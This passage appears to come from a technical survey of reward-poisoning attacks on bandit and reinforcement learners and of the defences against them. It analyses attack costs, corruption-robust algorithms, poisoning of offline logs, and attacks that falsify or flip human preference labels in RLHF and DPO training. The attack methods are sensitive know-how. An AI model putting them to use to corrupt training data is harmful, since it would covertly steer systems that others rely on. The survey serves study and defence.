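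The attackable and the resistant Half-Cheetah are the same robot with the same physics and differ only in their learned features, which is the most important fact about these results for nonlinear tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write in their conclusion that the test predicts attack success "in the original environments", but elsewhere they note that there may be no guarantee in those environments. The second statement fits the evidence better. The test predicted how a learner would behave when it used one set of features to represent the task, and another training run could turn a resistant system into an attackable one.

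## Minimum attack costs and learners that tolerate corruption

Some learners resist attack because of the features they use, and others because their designers built them to. Learners of the second kind come with a theorem that bounds their regret when an attacker changes the data by a total of at most C, the corruption budget. The theorem also implies a minimum total change that an attacker must make to cause a given amount of regret.

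### A lower bound on the attack cost

These theorems bound regret under the true rewards, not the poisoned ones. If the target policy is worse than the best policy by Δ per episode, a successful attack causes true regret of about ΔT over T episodes. An attack of cost C therefore fails against any learner whose true regret stays well below ΔT under corruption C.

Suppose a learner's regret over T rounds is at most √T + C², where C is the attack cost, and the attacker's target policy earns 0.2 less per round than the optimal policy. If T is 1,000,000, a successful attack causes regret of about 200,000, so C² must be at least about 199,000 and C at least about 446. If T is 100,000,000, C must be at least about 4,470. In general, if C is o(√T), the regret bound is o(T), but a successful attack causes regret linear in T, so C must be at least order √T.

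Rangi and colleagues use this argument to show that nobody can improve the √T rate of their attack on rewards and actions. They take the bound from Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, who let the attacker change rewards and transition probabilities after seeing the learner's action. Replacing an action fits this model, since it changes one step's mean reward by at most 1 and its transition probabilities by at most 2 in total. (Rangi and colleagues call the algorithm BARBAR-RL, but Chen and colleagues prove this bound for a different one, BrutePolicyElimination-RL.)

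The algorithm treats each policy as an arm and permanently discards policies that look clearly worse than the best. It uses the same recorded transitions to evaluate many policies, so the number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But it still has to compute over every policy, and there are about 10¹⁴⁰ of them with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. With a leading constant of one, the bound is about 1.4 million times √T, so it is vacuous for the first 20 billion episodes.

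These flaws don't affect the argument of Rangi and colleagues, who claim only that no attack with a lower-order cost works against every no-regret learner. One resistant learner proves this, even if no computer could run it. But the result doesn't show that the learners people actually use are resistant. Zuo's attack, for example, steers UCB with an attack cost of order √(log T).

### Two meanings of C

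Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed a bandit learner with regret of order K log²T/Δ + KC that does not need to know C. Under this bound, an attack can cause linear regret only if C grows in proportion to T. Yet the oracle attack steers every no-regret learner at sublinear cost.

The two results are compatible because they measure C differently. Gupta and colleagues use the measure of Lykouris and colleagues, which counts the largest change the attacker prepares for any arm, whether or not the learner pulls it:

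C′ = Σₜ maxₐ | rₜ(a) − r̂ₜ(a) |.

In the two-armed example with means 0.7 and 0.5, the oracle attack has a cost of at most 6,000 over a million rounds by Jun and colleagues' measure, but C′ is 300,000. The learner's true regret is nearly 200,000, which is consistent with a bound of order C′.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, emphasise the order of moves, which protects the learner only if the attacker must move first and her cost counts the changes she prepares for every arm, not just the one pulled. If only the pulled arm counts, moving first does not hinder her, because the oracle attack follows a fixed rule that she could commit to before play begins, as Ma and Zhou's attacker does. If every arm counts but she moves second, she can prepare a change only for the arm the learner has just pulled.

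Gupta and colleagues' learner takes advantage of these two rules by choosing arms at random. Suppose it pulls one arm on a random 1% of a million rounds, or 10,000 times. An attacker who spreads a budget of 3,000 over all the rounds in advance spends only about 30 on those pulls, which moves the arm's average by 0.003. An attacker who sees each choice first can spend all 3,000 on them and move the average by 0.3.

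### Tolerating a known budget

A learner that knows C in advance can also withstand an attacker who moves second. Wang and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues (2018) first proposed for attackers who commit in advance. It pulls all surviving arms equally often, and it discards an arm permanently once the arm's average is more than

2 [ √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N ]

below the highest average, where N is the number of pulls of each arm. The first term allows for noise, and the second for the most an attacker could have moved an average. Because of the second term, an arm with gap Δ survives for an extra C/Δ pulls or so. Each of these pulls costs Δ, so the extra regret is of order C per arm whatever the gap. The total regret is

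O( Σₖ log T/Δₖ + KC ).

The learner incurs part of this regret even when nobody attacks. For the same two arms, suppose T = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and the observed averages equal the true means. With C set to zero, the learner discards the worse arm after about 1,820 pulls, with a regret of 364. With C set to 1,000, it discards that arm after about 15,300 pulls, with a regret of about 3,050.

An attacker who can exceed the budget can defeat this learner. If she lowers every reward from the better arm to zero, the learner discards that arm after about 5,200 pulls, by which point she has reduced rewards by a total of about 3,700. From then on, the learner loses 0.2 per round.

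The factor K in the bound is unavoidable when the attacker sees the learner's choice before acting. Suppose one of 30 arms gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker changes the 1 to 0 whenever the learner pulls the rewarding arm. With C = 1,000, she can do this 1,000 times. After 15,000 rounds, at least half the arms have been pulled no more than 1,000 times each. If the rewarding arm is one of these, the learner has lost at least 14,000 in reward. An attacker who had to act before seeing the learner's choice would use 1 unit of her budget on every round, so she could hide the arm for only 1,000 rounds.

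### The price of robustness without an attacker

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that every learner has to pay for robustness in this way if the attacker moves second. Let R be an upper bound on the learner's honest regret, meaning its regret when nobody attacks. The proof compares two problems:

1. In the first problem, two arms have means 0.25 and 0.125, and nobody attacks. Each pull of the second arm costs 0.125, so the learner pulls it at most 8R times.
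2. In the second problem, the second arm's mean is 0.375, which makes it the better arm. The attacker subtracts 0.25 whenever the learner pulls it.
3. The learner receives the same rewards in both problems, so it again pulls the second arm at most 8R times. The attack costs at most 8R × 0.25 = 2R.
4. The learner loses 0.125 on all the other rounds. If R is at most T/16, its true regret is at least T/16.

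With R = 2,000 and a million rounds, an attack costing at most 4,000 causes a regret of at least 123,000. (In the published proof, the second arm's features differ between the two problems, and the learner could notice this. The argument still works if the features stay fixed and θ changes instead.)

The theorem also implies that a learner that keeps its regret sublinear against every attack of cost C cannot guarantee regret below C/2 when there is no attack. For example, a learner that tolerates attacks of cost 10,000 must have a regret of at least 5,000 in some environment without an attack.

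### Tolerating an unknown budget

A learner that does not know C cannot tune its honest regret to C. Suppose its regret is of order T^α + C^β for every C, with α at least 1/2. Its honest regret is then of order T^α, and an attack with C of that order can force linear regret. So (T^α)^β must be at least of order T, which means β must be at least 1/α. A learner with honest regret √T therefore cannot do better than √T + C². Wang and colleagues also rule out any bound that adds a power of C to a power of log T, so a learner with logarithmic honest regret cannot have a guarantee of this kind.

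Bogunovic and colleagues achieve the C² term for linear bandits, up to logarithmic factors, and Wang and colleagues achieve it for ordinary bandits. Both eliminate arms in phases that double in length, and the learner assumes a smaller corruption budget in later phases. In Wang and colleagues' version, with two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget starts at 500 and falls to 1 by the last phase.

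The learner is safe until the assumed budget falls below the true C. At that point each arm gets on the order of T/C pulls per phase, so the attacker can move an arm's average by about C/(T/C) = C²/T. This may make the learner discard the best arm, but only if another arm within about C²/T of it survives. Losing that much on each of T rounds gives a total regret of about C².

Bogunovic and colleagues tested their robust learner with 50 arms, 5 features, 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of C = 150. They delayed the attack on it until the assumed budget had fallen below 150, since an earlier attack would have been much less effective. Its average regret was similar to that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which they attacked from the start. In the two worst of ten runs, however, the standard learners' regret grew linearly, while the robust learner's levelled off.

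A learner can tolerate more corruption if it accepts higher regret when there is none. Wang and colleagues run many copies of a learner, each with a different assumed budget, and use a selection algorithm to choose among them. One version has expected regret Õ(√(KC) T^(2/3)), which stays sublinear as long as C is o(T^(2/3)). At T = 1,000,000, this threshold for C is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a bound of √T + C². These thresholds are only orders of growth, so the bound can be weak even when C is below them. With two arms, C = 4,000 and a constant of one, it is about 894,000, close to the maximum possible regret.

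A learner can escape the trade-off if its environment keeps supplying varied data. Bogunovic and colleagues consider a linear bandit in which the arms' features change randomly from round to round. Their learner always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward and never explores deliberately. Its error in estimating θ after t rounds is at most

32 √(d log(2Td/δ)) / (λ√t) + 16C/(λt),

where d is the number of features and λ measures how varied the features are. To keep the estimate wrong by a fixed amount, the attacker has to spend in proportion to t. The learner's regret is therefore of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms and the factor 1/λ, even though it does not know C and the attacker moves second. The two-problem proof does not apply here, because the attacker cannot stop the learner from collecting information about the other arms.

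In simulations with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, this learner's regret had nearly stopped growing by the end when the random changes had a standard deviation of 0.5. Without random changes, regret was still growing linearly under one of the attacks.

### Robust learners for MDPs

In an MDP the attacker may also change where actions lead, which does more damage. Lykouris and colleagues (2021) gave the first results for this case. They measure corruption by the number of corrupted episodes, C, so a tiny change to one reward counts as much as rewriting the whole episode. Their worst-case regret bound is of order C√T + C². With C = 10, T = 1,000,000 and constants set to one, this bound is 10,100, whereas a bound of √T + C² would be 1,100.

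Chen and colleagues removed the product C√T from the regret bound and measured the size of the changes, with separate totals Cʳ for rewards and Cᵖ for transition probabilities. Their BARBAR-RL assumes that the attacker must commit before seeing the learner's policy, and it extends Gupta and colleagues' random choice of arms to policies. Its regret grows linearly with Cʳ but quadratically with Cᵖ. An attacker who changes transitions can first corrupt the learner's estimates unnoticed and then repeatedly force the learner to restart its data collection, so that it keeps acting on the bad estimates.

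Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) also removed the quadratic term. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) gives their rate as √T plus the total corruption of losses and transitions, and notes a matching lower bound. Their learner does not know C, so by the trade-off its guarantee can hold only if the attacker must commit in advance and C also counts corruption of actions the learner does not take.

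| Learner | When the attacker acts | What counts as corruption | Order of regret | Must the learner know C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (2018), bandits | Before the choice | Largest change to any arm | K(log T + C)/Δ | Yes |
| The same, second algorithm | Before the choice | Largest change to any arm | K²C log T/Δ | No |
| Gupta and colleagues, bandits | Before the choice | Largest change to any arm | K log²T/Δ + KC | No |
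| Bogunovic and colleagues, linear bandits | After the choice | Change to the chosen arm | √(dT) + d^(3/2) C log T | Yes |
| The same, unknown budget | After the choice | Change to the chosen arm | √(dT) + d^(3/2) C log T + C² | No |
| Wang and colleagues, bandits | After the choice | Change to the chosen arm | K log T/Δ + KC | Yes |
| The same, unknown budget | After the choice | Change to the chosen arm | √(KT) + KC² | No |
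| Lykouris and colleagues (2021), MDPs | Before the choice | Number of corrupted episodes | C√T + C² | No |
| Chen and colleagues, BARBAR-RL | Before the choice | Largest change at each step | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) | No |
| Chen and colleagues, BrutePolicyElimination-RL | After the choice | Largest change at each step | √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)² | No |
| Wei, Dann and Zimmert, MDPs | Before the choice | Total change to losses and transitions | √T + C | No |

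(The rows for MDPs omit factors of S, A and H.)

Two papers from 2026 give bounds that appear to grow more slowly than C. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) proves regret of order U + √(UC), plus a term that does not depend on C, where

U = Σₛ Σₐ H² log²T / Δ(s, a)

and the inner sum is over the non-optimal actions. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the same form with a larger U. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes, all gaps equal to 0.2 and constants of one, U is about 7.6 million in the first paper and 76 billion in the second. The maximum possible regret is 10 million.

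When C exceeds U, √(UC) is smaller than C. But no learner can keep its true regret below order C, because an attacker can make all actions look equally good for about C rounds, leaving the learner to guess. The 2026 bounds must therefore apply to regret measured on the altered losses. Wang and colleagues note that in bandits the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C. Converting the bounds to true regret adds back a term linear in C, so these learners are no harder to steer than the others.

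### Checking some of the rewards

All these limits apply to learners that see only rewards the attacker may have altered. A shop might be able to check some of these rewards, for example by confirming that a purchase took place. Rangi, Tran-Thanh, Xu and Franceschetti (2022) study this defence in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*.

A calculation shows why verifying a few rewards can be enough. Suppose the learner pulls each of two arms m times, verifies every reward, and from then on always pulls the arm with the higher verified average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the arms' mean rewards differ by Δ, the learner chooses the wrong arm with probability at most exp(−mΔ²). For Δ = 0.2 and m = 346, this bound is about one in a million. Over a million rounds, the learner verifies 692 rewards, and its expected regret is about 69 however much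 the attacker corrupts the other rewards.

The number of checks grows only as log T/Δ². A learner that does not know Δ can keep verifying until the arms' confidence intervals no longer overlap, which also takes on the order of log T/Δ² checks. But if the attacker can also replace actions, the learner has to verify which action the environment received, since a genuine reward may belong to the wrong arm.

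### Working backwards from the attack

A defender who knows how the attacker chooses which rewards to alter can consider which original rewards would have led to the observed ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compute the policy with the best worst-case performance across these possible original rewards.

Suppose the attacker may alter both arms and makes the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that puts the second arm ahead by 0.1. The attack lowers the first arm's mean from 0.7 to 0.55 and raises the second's from 0.5 to 0.65. The defender sees a lead of exactly 0.1, as the attack would produce, and concludes that the original means were 0.55 + x and 0.65 − x for some x ≥ 0. If means cannot exceed 1, always pulling the second arm might earn as little as 0.2. Pulling each arm half the time earns 0.6 on average whatever x is, and no other policy has a better worst case. Without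 the defence, the attack would reduce the average reward from 0.7 to 0.5, so the defence recovers half the loss.

The defence does not help against the oracle attack, which leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. The defender would see a mean of 0.4 for the first arm and 0.5 for the target, and conclude that the first arm's original mean was at least 0.4. In the worst case it was exactly 0.4, so the cautious choice is still the target. The defender must also know the attacker's margin. A defender who expected a margin of 0.05 would take the observed lead of 0.1 as genuine and pull the target.

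In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn such a parameter by trial and error. In each of T rounds, an attacker with an unlimited budget sees the true rewards of an MDP and poisons them. The defender sees the poisoned rewards, picks one of D parameter values and computes a policy. The defender then learns how well the policy scored under the true rewards, and the attacker adapts to the defender's choices.

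The defender treats the D parameter values as arms and chooses among them with Exp3. Her regret over T rounds against the best single value in hindsight is O(√(TD log D)), and no method can improve on the √T rate when the true rewards vary arbitrarily. With 10 values, 10,000 rounds and a constant of one, the bound is about 480, or 0.048 per round on a scale where the best possible score is 1. If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm has regret between log T and T^(1/3), which is lower when the attacker changes strategy more slowly. Defences that ignore the attack's structure or the poisoned rewards can have linear regret by the same measure.

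Low regret here means only that the defender did about as well as the best available parameter value. If every value leads to the target policy, the attack succeeds even though her regret is zero. The defender also needs a true score after every round, so she must in effect verify each outcome. An attacker who could alter those scores would be attacking an Exp3 learner through its feedback, which Ma and Zhou did with sublinear attack cost.

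## Offline data, human preferences and deep networks

A learner that trains on a stored dataset takes no actions while it learns, so it has no online regret for an attacker to exploit. Theorems about such learners rely instead on how the learner computes a policy from the data. Work on human preferences and deep networks also replaces the regret bound with other assumptions about the learner.

### Fitting a model to poisoned data

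*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a learner that first estimates an MDP from a log of past interactions, then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The learner's estimate uses the average recorded reward for each state-action pair and the observed frequency of each next state. The attacker reads the whole log before training, knows both steps, and can change the recorded rewards but not the states or actions.

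The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies three conditions:

- R̂(s, a) is the average of the altered rewards recorded for (s, a);
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)), where P̂ is the estimated transition probability and the sum runs over next states s′;
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and off-target action a.

All three are linear in the unknowns, so standard software can find the smallest attack. Because the attacker has in effect already done the learner's calculation, a learner that works as described is certain to adopt π†.

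Ma and colleagues prove that a solution always exists. They give every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of zero, then work out the rewards that produce those values. The rewards are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the others, or 0.1 and −0.9 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so rewards of 1 and 0 would work equally well.

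This attacker can therefore make the learner adopt any policy, even if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. That limit made the attack impossible in Rangi and colleagues' two-state example, but their attacker could not alter the target's rewards. An online attacker who raises the target's reward must do so on nearly every round, whereas an attacker who edits a log changes each record only once, however often the learner later takes the action.

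The cost depends on G, the largest amount by which the best off-target action beats the target action in any state of the unaltered data, plus the margin ε. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, that change lies between

G(1 − γ)/2 and G(1 + γ)/2.

Zhang and colleagues' thresholds for Q-learning contain the same two factors. The smallest total change the attacker needs lies between N_min × G(1 − γ)/2 and T × G(1 + γ)/2, where T is the number of records and N_min is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, G = 1 and 1,000 records for each of 100 pairs, this total is between 50 and 95,000.

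The bounds are far apart, but both grow in proportion to the size of the dataset when every pair has the same number of records. Online attacks can succeed with a sublinear amount of corruption because the learner stops producing off-target data once the attack takes effect. An offline dataset already contains those data, so the attacker has to outweigh them.

Ma and colleagues ran the attack on four small problems, minimising the Euclidean size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares).

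| Task | Records | Size of the original rewards | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, make the learner move instead of stay | 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Grid, send the learner along a different path | One per state-action pair | 21.61 | 2.64 |
| Grid, send the learner to a different exit | One per state-action pair | 11.09 | 0.38 |
| Simulated vehicle, stop at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) | 400 | 112.94 | 0.73 |

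The attack succeeded each time, but the size of the original rewards is a poor basis for judging the size of the attack. Adding 100 to every reward would make the attack look tiny without making it any easier. For the vehicle, the typical change per record, about 0.04, is a more useful measure.

The vehicle's controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, which fits a linear model of the motion and a quadratic loss, then computes the best control policy. The attacker can therefore only target a policy that is the best one for some quadratic loss. She could move the vehicle's destination, for example, but could not install a policy that brakes only in one corner of the plane.

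### Learners that allow for uncertainty

Many offline learners are more cautious than Ma and colleagues' victim. Suppose a learner subtracts 1/√N from the average reward of an action with N records, because the average of a small sample may be high by chance. If the log contains the target action 4 times and a rival 400 times, the learner subtracts 0.5 from the target's average and 0.05 from the rival's. The attacker must then raise the target's average more than 0.45 above the rival's, so a lead of 0.1 would fail.

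*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who does not know which learning algorithm her victims use. Several agents learn from the same log, and each may adopt the solution of any game that is plausible given the data. The attacker therefore aims to make the target policy a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium in every plausible game, so that each agent's target action beats its alternatives by a margin ι whatever the other agents do at that step.

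Suppose rewards lie between −b and b, and the learner's estimate of each mean reward could be wrong by up to ρ. The attacker can do no more than record b for each agent's target action and −b for its other actions. At the first of H steps, the least favourable plausible game looks like this:

1. The target action earns b − ρ on each of the H steps.
2. An alternative earns −b + ρ once, then up to b on each of the remaining H − 1 steps.
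3. The target's lead is therefore 2b − 2ρ − (H − 1)ρ, or 2b − (H + 1)ρ.

The attack is feasible whenever ι is no larger than this lead at every state, joint action and step. More data make ρ smaller, so Wu and colleagues can turn the condition into a sample size. With a standard confidence interval that fails with probability at most δ, it is enough that the log contains each combination of state, joint action and step at least

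4b² (H + 1)² log(HSA_joint/δ) / (2b − ι)²

times, where A_joint is the number of joint actions. For two agents with 5 actions each, 20 states, 10 steps, b = 1, δ = 0.05 and ι = 0.1, that is about 1,540 records of each of 5,000 combinations. A perfectly balanced log would need about 770,000 episodes. Reducing ι to almost nothing still leaves a requirement of about 1,390 records, so nearly all of it comes from the learner's uncertainty.

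If even one combination is missing from the log, there are learners that an attacker can't steer by changing the recorded rewards. But a defender can't rely on sparse data for protection, because the attacker needs every combination only to guarantee success against every learner. A learner that ignores its own uncertainty may follow the target after far fewer records.

Attacking each agent separately can waste effort. In Wu and colleagues' example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. Depending on the other agent's choice, an agent earns 3 or 1 from action 1 and 2 or 0 from action 2. Action 1 earns 1 more than action 2 whatever the other agent does, so an attacker who wants both agents to choose it doesn't need to change anything. But if the log mostly contains cases where action 1 earned 1 and action 2 earned 2, an agent that ignored the other's choices would prefer action 2. An attacker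 who treated each agent as a lone learner would make unnecessary changes to correct that preference.

The total change that the general attack makes to the logs can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Each target action must be the agent's best choice against every combination of the others' actions, and n agents with A actions each have A^(n−1) such combinations. Wu and colleagues construct logs for which the total change must be at least proportional to nA^(n−1). If every agent has five actions, adding a third agent to a group of two multiplies that bound by 7.5. Making the target only a Nash equilibrium could require less change, but the agents might then settle on some other equilibrium.

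*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier work for assuming that an offline learner can find the globally optimal policy, because recent algorithms often don't. Some of them learn good behaviour from good data almost regardless of the recorded rewards, so changing only the rewards may affect them less than it would affect a planner. In the paper's experiments, a black-box attack was much more efficient than random changes to the rewards.

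### Online learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks where nobody can write down a suitable reward. People compare two outputs, or two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and say which they prefer. The learner infers a reward function from their answers. Developers use RLHF to train language models and other systems.

Most of the theory describes the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

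σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ 73% of the time if τ₁ is worth 1 more, and 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5 more.

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study an attacker who intercepts the answers to the victim's preference queries. The victim asks how trajectories compare with a fixed reference trajectory, converts the answers into estimated rewards, and passes these to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Instead of a regret bound, the paper assumes a sample-complexity guarantee that, with high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within ϵ of the best even if its rewards are slightly wrong.

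The attacker makes the answers fit a false reward function that gives zero reward to every trajectory the target policy could not produce. Yang and colleagues prove that the target policy is optimal under this function and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a policy whose value is within ϵ of the target policy's.

They then claim that the learned policy also behaves like the target, with a total variation distance of at most ϵ/H between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of trajectories. The claim is too strong, because the proof takes every target trajectory to have the maximum reward, H, which the theorem does not assume. The argument supports only a limit of ϵ/r_min, where r_min is the lowest true reward of any target trajectory. With H = 5, ϵ = 0.1 and r_min = 1, the limit is 0.1 instead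 of 0.02. If the target earns no reward, all policies tie under the false rewards and the theorem guarantees no resemblance. Liu and Lai's mixed attack on several agents has the same weakness.

The cost is the number of answers the attacker changes. Yang and colleagues bound it by

Õ( d² / (ϵ²α²) ),

where d measures how many different trajectories the learner may have to ask about before it can predict the rest, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. But the proof obtains this by counting every comparison the learner requests. An attacker who falsified all the answers would satisfy the same bound, so the theorem does not show that the attack needs to change only a small share of them.

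The number of comparisons is also unrealistic. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, d is 605, α is 0.196 and the estimated rewards must be accurate to 0.0025. With a leading constant of one, their formula requires about 28 billion comparisons for each queried trajectory. Longer trajectories require even more, because their rewards can differ more widely and σ is almost flat at large differences. If differences can reach 10 instead of 1, the factor 1/α² becomes about 19 million times larger.

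The theorem also assumes that either the target policy could produce the reference trajectory or the trajectory's true reward is zero. The victim generates this trajectory by acting at random. With five actions and ten steps, its random actions would match a given target policy at every step about once in ten million attempts.

In the simulation, the learner moved around an 11 × 11 grid, and the comparisons were between single actions. Moving right earned 0.8 on average, and moving down, the attacker's target, earned 0.2. The learner mostly moved right without an attack and mostly moved down under attack. The number of attacked trajectories, averaged over five runs, grew sublinearly. The reference was a downward move, so the assumption about it held by design.

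Yang and colleagues also propose a defence for a learner that knows the attacker can change at most C answers about any one trajectory. It asks for

max{ 256 d log(4d/δ) / (ϵ₀²α²), 32 C√d / (αϵ₀) }

comparisons per queried trajectory, where ϵ₀ is the required accuracy of the rewards, and then finds a policy within ϵ of the truly best one with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the learner asks m times, C false answers can move the average by at most C/m. The defence also raises each average slightly to encourage exploration, but in the proof this correction only adds to the possible error.

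The defended learner chose the best action on 97.72% of 25 million trajectories, the same share as an undefended learner with no attacker. This is weak evidence for the defence. By the paper's formulas, the attacker could change about 5 million of 8 trillion answers per trajectory, or one in 1.6 million. Such an attack would barely change the average of an undefended learner that asked as many questions, and Yang and colleagues do not report testing such a learner.

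### Flipping stored preference labels

Developers can also train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without first estimating a reward function. It makes preferred responses more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they are under a reference policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses an attacker who reverses some of the preference labels before training. Its theorems cover log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to exp(ψ·θ), where ψ is a known feature vector and θ is the parameter vector the learner fits.

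The analysis concerns the gradient of the training loss, the vector that determines which way training moves θ. Reversing one label always changes this gradient by the same vector, whatever θ currently is. The length of the vector is at most 2β, where β is a parameter of the loss. Training settles exactly at the target policy only if the changes from the reversed labels cancel g, the gradient that the unaltered data produce there. An attacker therefore has to reverse at least

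‖g‖ / (2β)

labels. If β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 20, that is 100. A lower β weakens each reversal, but it weakens the pull of the honest labels in much the same proportion, so it is not in itself a defence. A larger dataset does help. The loss adds up all the comparisons, so twice as many with the same mix of answers roughly doubles both ‖g‖ and the minimum number of reversals. For an attacker who appends comparisons instead of reversing labels, the paper cites a similar result by Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in which the number required also grows linearly with the dataset.

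Some attacks are impossible because the available changes point in too many different directions. Let B be the length of the longest change vector, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two of them. No set of K reversals can install the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B² [ K + μK(K − 1) ].

In the example, with B = 0.2 and μ = 0.2, this rules out every attack with 221 or fewer reversals, whatever method the attacker uses. But μ depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, so two nearly identical comparisons can bring it close to 1, and the limit then falls back to about 100.

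Even with enough reversals, an attacker may have no combination that works. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all such problems. The paper assumes that a working combination exists and proves conditions under which its two search methods find it. For a greedy method on vectors of equal length, the condition is μ < 1/(2K − 1). For ten reversals (K = 10), the guarantee requires μ below 0.053.

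The experiments are designed to satisfy that assumption. Each trial reverses a random set of labels and treats the result as the target. The search method is then used to identify which labels were reversed. On synthetic data with μ ≈ 0.197, the guarantee covers at most three reversals. The greedy method found all the reversed labels when there were three or fewer, and missed a gradually increasing share as the number rose above three.

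On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found all seven hidden reversals. The resulting policy was about 0.224 away from the policy trained on unaltered labels, while the recovered attack was 0.012 away from the intended one in the dataset runs. These results show that the methods can recover a planted attack and that reversing 14% of the labels changes the policy. We can't infer from them how many labels an attacker would have to reverse to produce a particular harmful policy, or whether any number would be enough.

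### Why deep networks lack a regret bound

A deep reinforcement learner represents its policy or its Q-values with a neural network. Regret proofs for tabular MDPs count visits to each state, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to the same state. Proofs for linear MDPs need known features, but a network changes its features as it learns. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the network that best fits the data. Many deep learners explore by adding random noise to their actions, which can take exponentially long to reach distant states, as in the five-state chain.

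Regret analysis is sometimes possible with continuous states. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds the attack cost in continuous problems. It assumes a learner with sublinear regret, so it follows the earlier reduction.

Early attacks on deep learners were less general. Sun, Huo and Huang's 2020 attack could push a learner toward a policy the attacker chose, but the attacker had to know the learning algorithm. It also worked only on learners that train on data from their current policy, and it altered rewards a batch at a time. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented attacks that required no knowledge of the algorithm or the environment. By altering rewards on a small fraction of steps, these attacks made several common learners, including DQN, PPO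 and SAC, adopt low-performing policies, but the attacker could not choose which ones.

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study a black-box attacker with a chosen target. Instead of a regret bound, they assume that an efficient learner takes the best actions, or actions close to them, for most of its training. They prove a lower bound on the attack's efficiency under this assumption.

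### What Xu and Singh's theorem assumes

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version, define efficiency by three numbers:

- the average distance e between the learner's actions and the target's, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible (with discrete actions, e is simply the share of off-target steps);
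- the expected total change to the rewards, C;
- the largest change on any step, B.

Lower values mean a more efficient attack, so a lower bound on efficiency takes the form of upper limits on these numbers. Suppose that, in a given environment, the learner's average distance from the best actions over T steps is at most δ, except with probability p. If the target policy is the best one in the poisoned environment, then

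e ≤ δ + p and C ≤ (δ + p) T B.

The first limit adds the largest possible distance, 1, for the runs where the learner fails. The second holds because the attacker lowers the reward by B times the action's distance from the target, so she leaves the reward for target actions unchanged. With discrete actions, this is Jun and colleagues' constant attack. Xu and Singh also prove that, among attacks under the same limit on changes at each distance, this one gives the target the largest lead over other policies.

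For T = 240,000, B = 3, δ = 0.08 and p = 0.02, the theorem limits e to 0.1 and C to 72,000, or 0.3 per step. Unless δ and p shrink as T grows, the limit on C is linear in T, so the theorem would not establish sublinear cost. The theorem also assumes what is hardest to prove. The attacker doesn't know the environment, so she can't calculate whether B is large enough to make the target best. Even if it is, the theorem assumes that the learner can learn in the poisoned environment. A regret bound would prove this assumption for a whole class of environments, whereas Xu and Singh support it with experiments.

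### Attacks on simulated tasks

In the 2023 experiments, Xu and Singh trained double dueling DQN, a network that estimates Q-values for discrete actions, on MountainCar for 240,000 steps, and TD3, which handles continuous actions, on HalfCheetah for 600,000 steps. They repeated each experiment ten times. The target policies were random, moderately good or expert. Even an expert target can be useful to an attacker if it behaves in a particular way that the attacker wants and the learner's owner does not.

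With a large enough B, the average distance between the learner's actions and the target's stayed small, as did the total change. With a somewhat smaller B, the distance rose slightly. In some cases, a very small B left the distance about as large as it was without an attack, probably because the target was no longer the best policy. Xu and Singh report average distance and cost rather than whether each run succeeded, so their results can't be compared directly with the success rates in the linear-MDP experiments.

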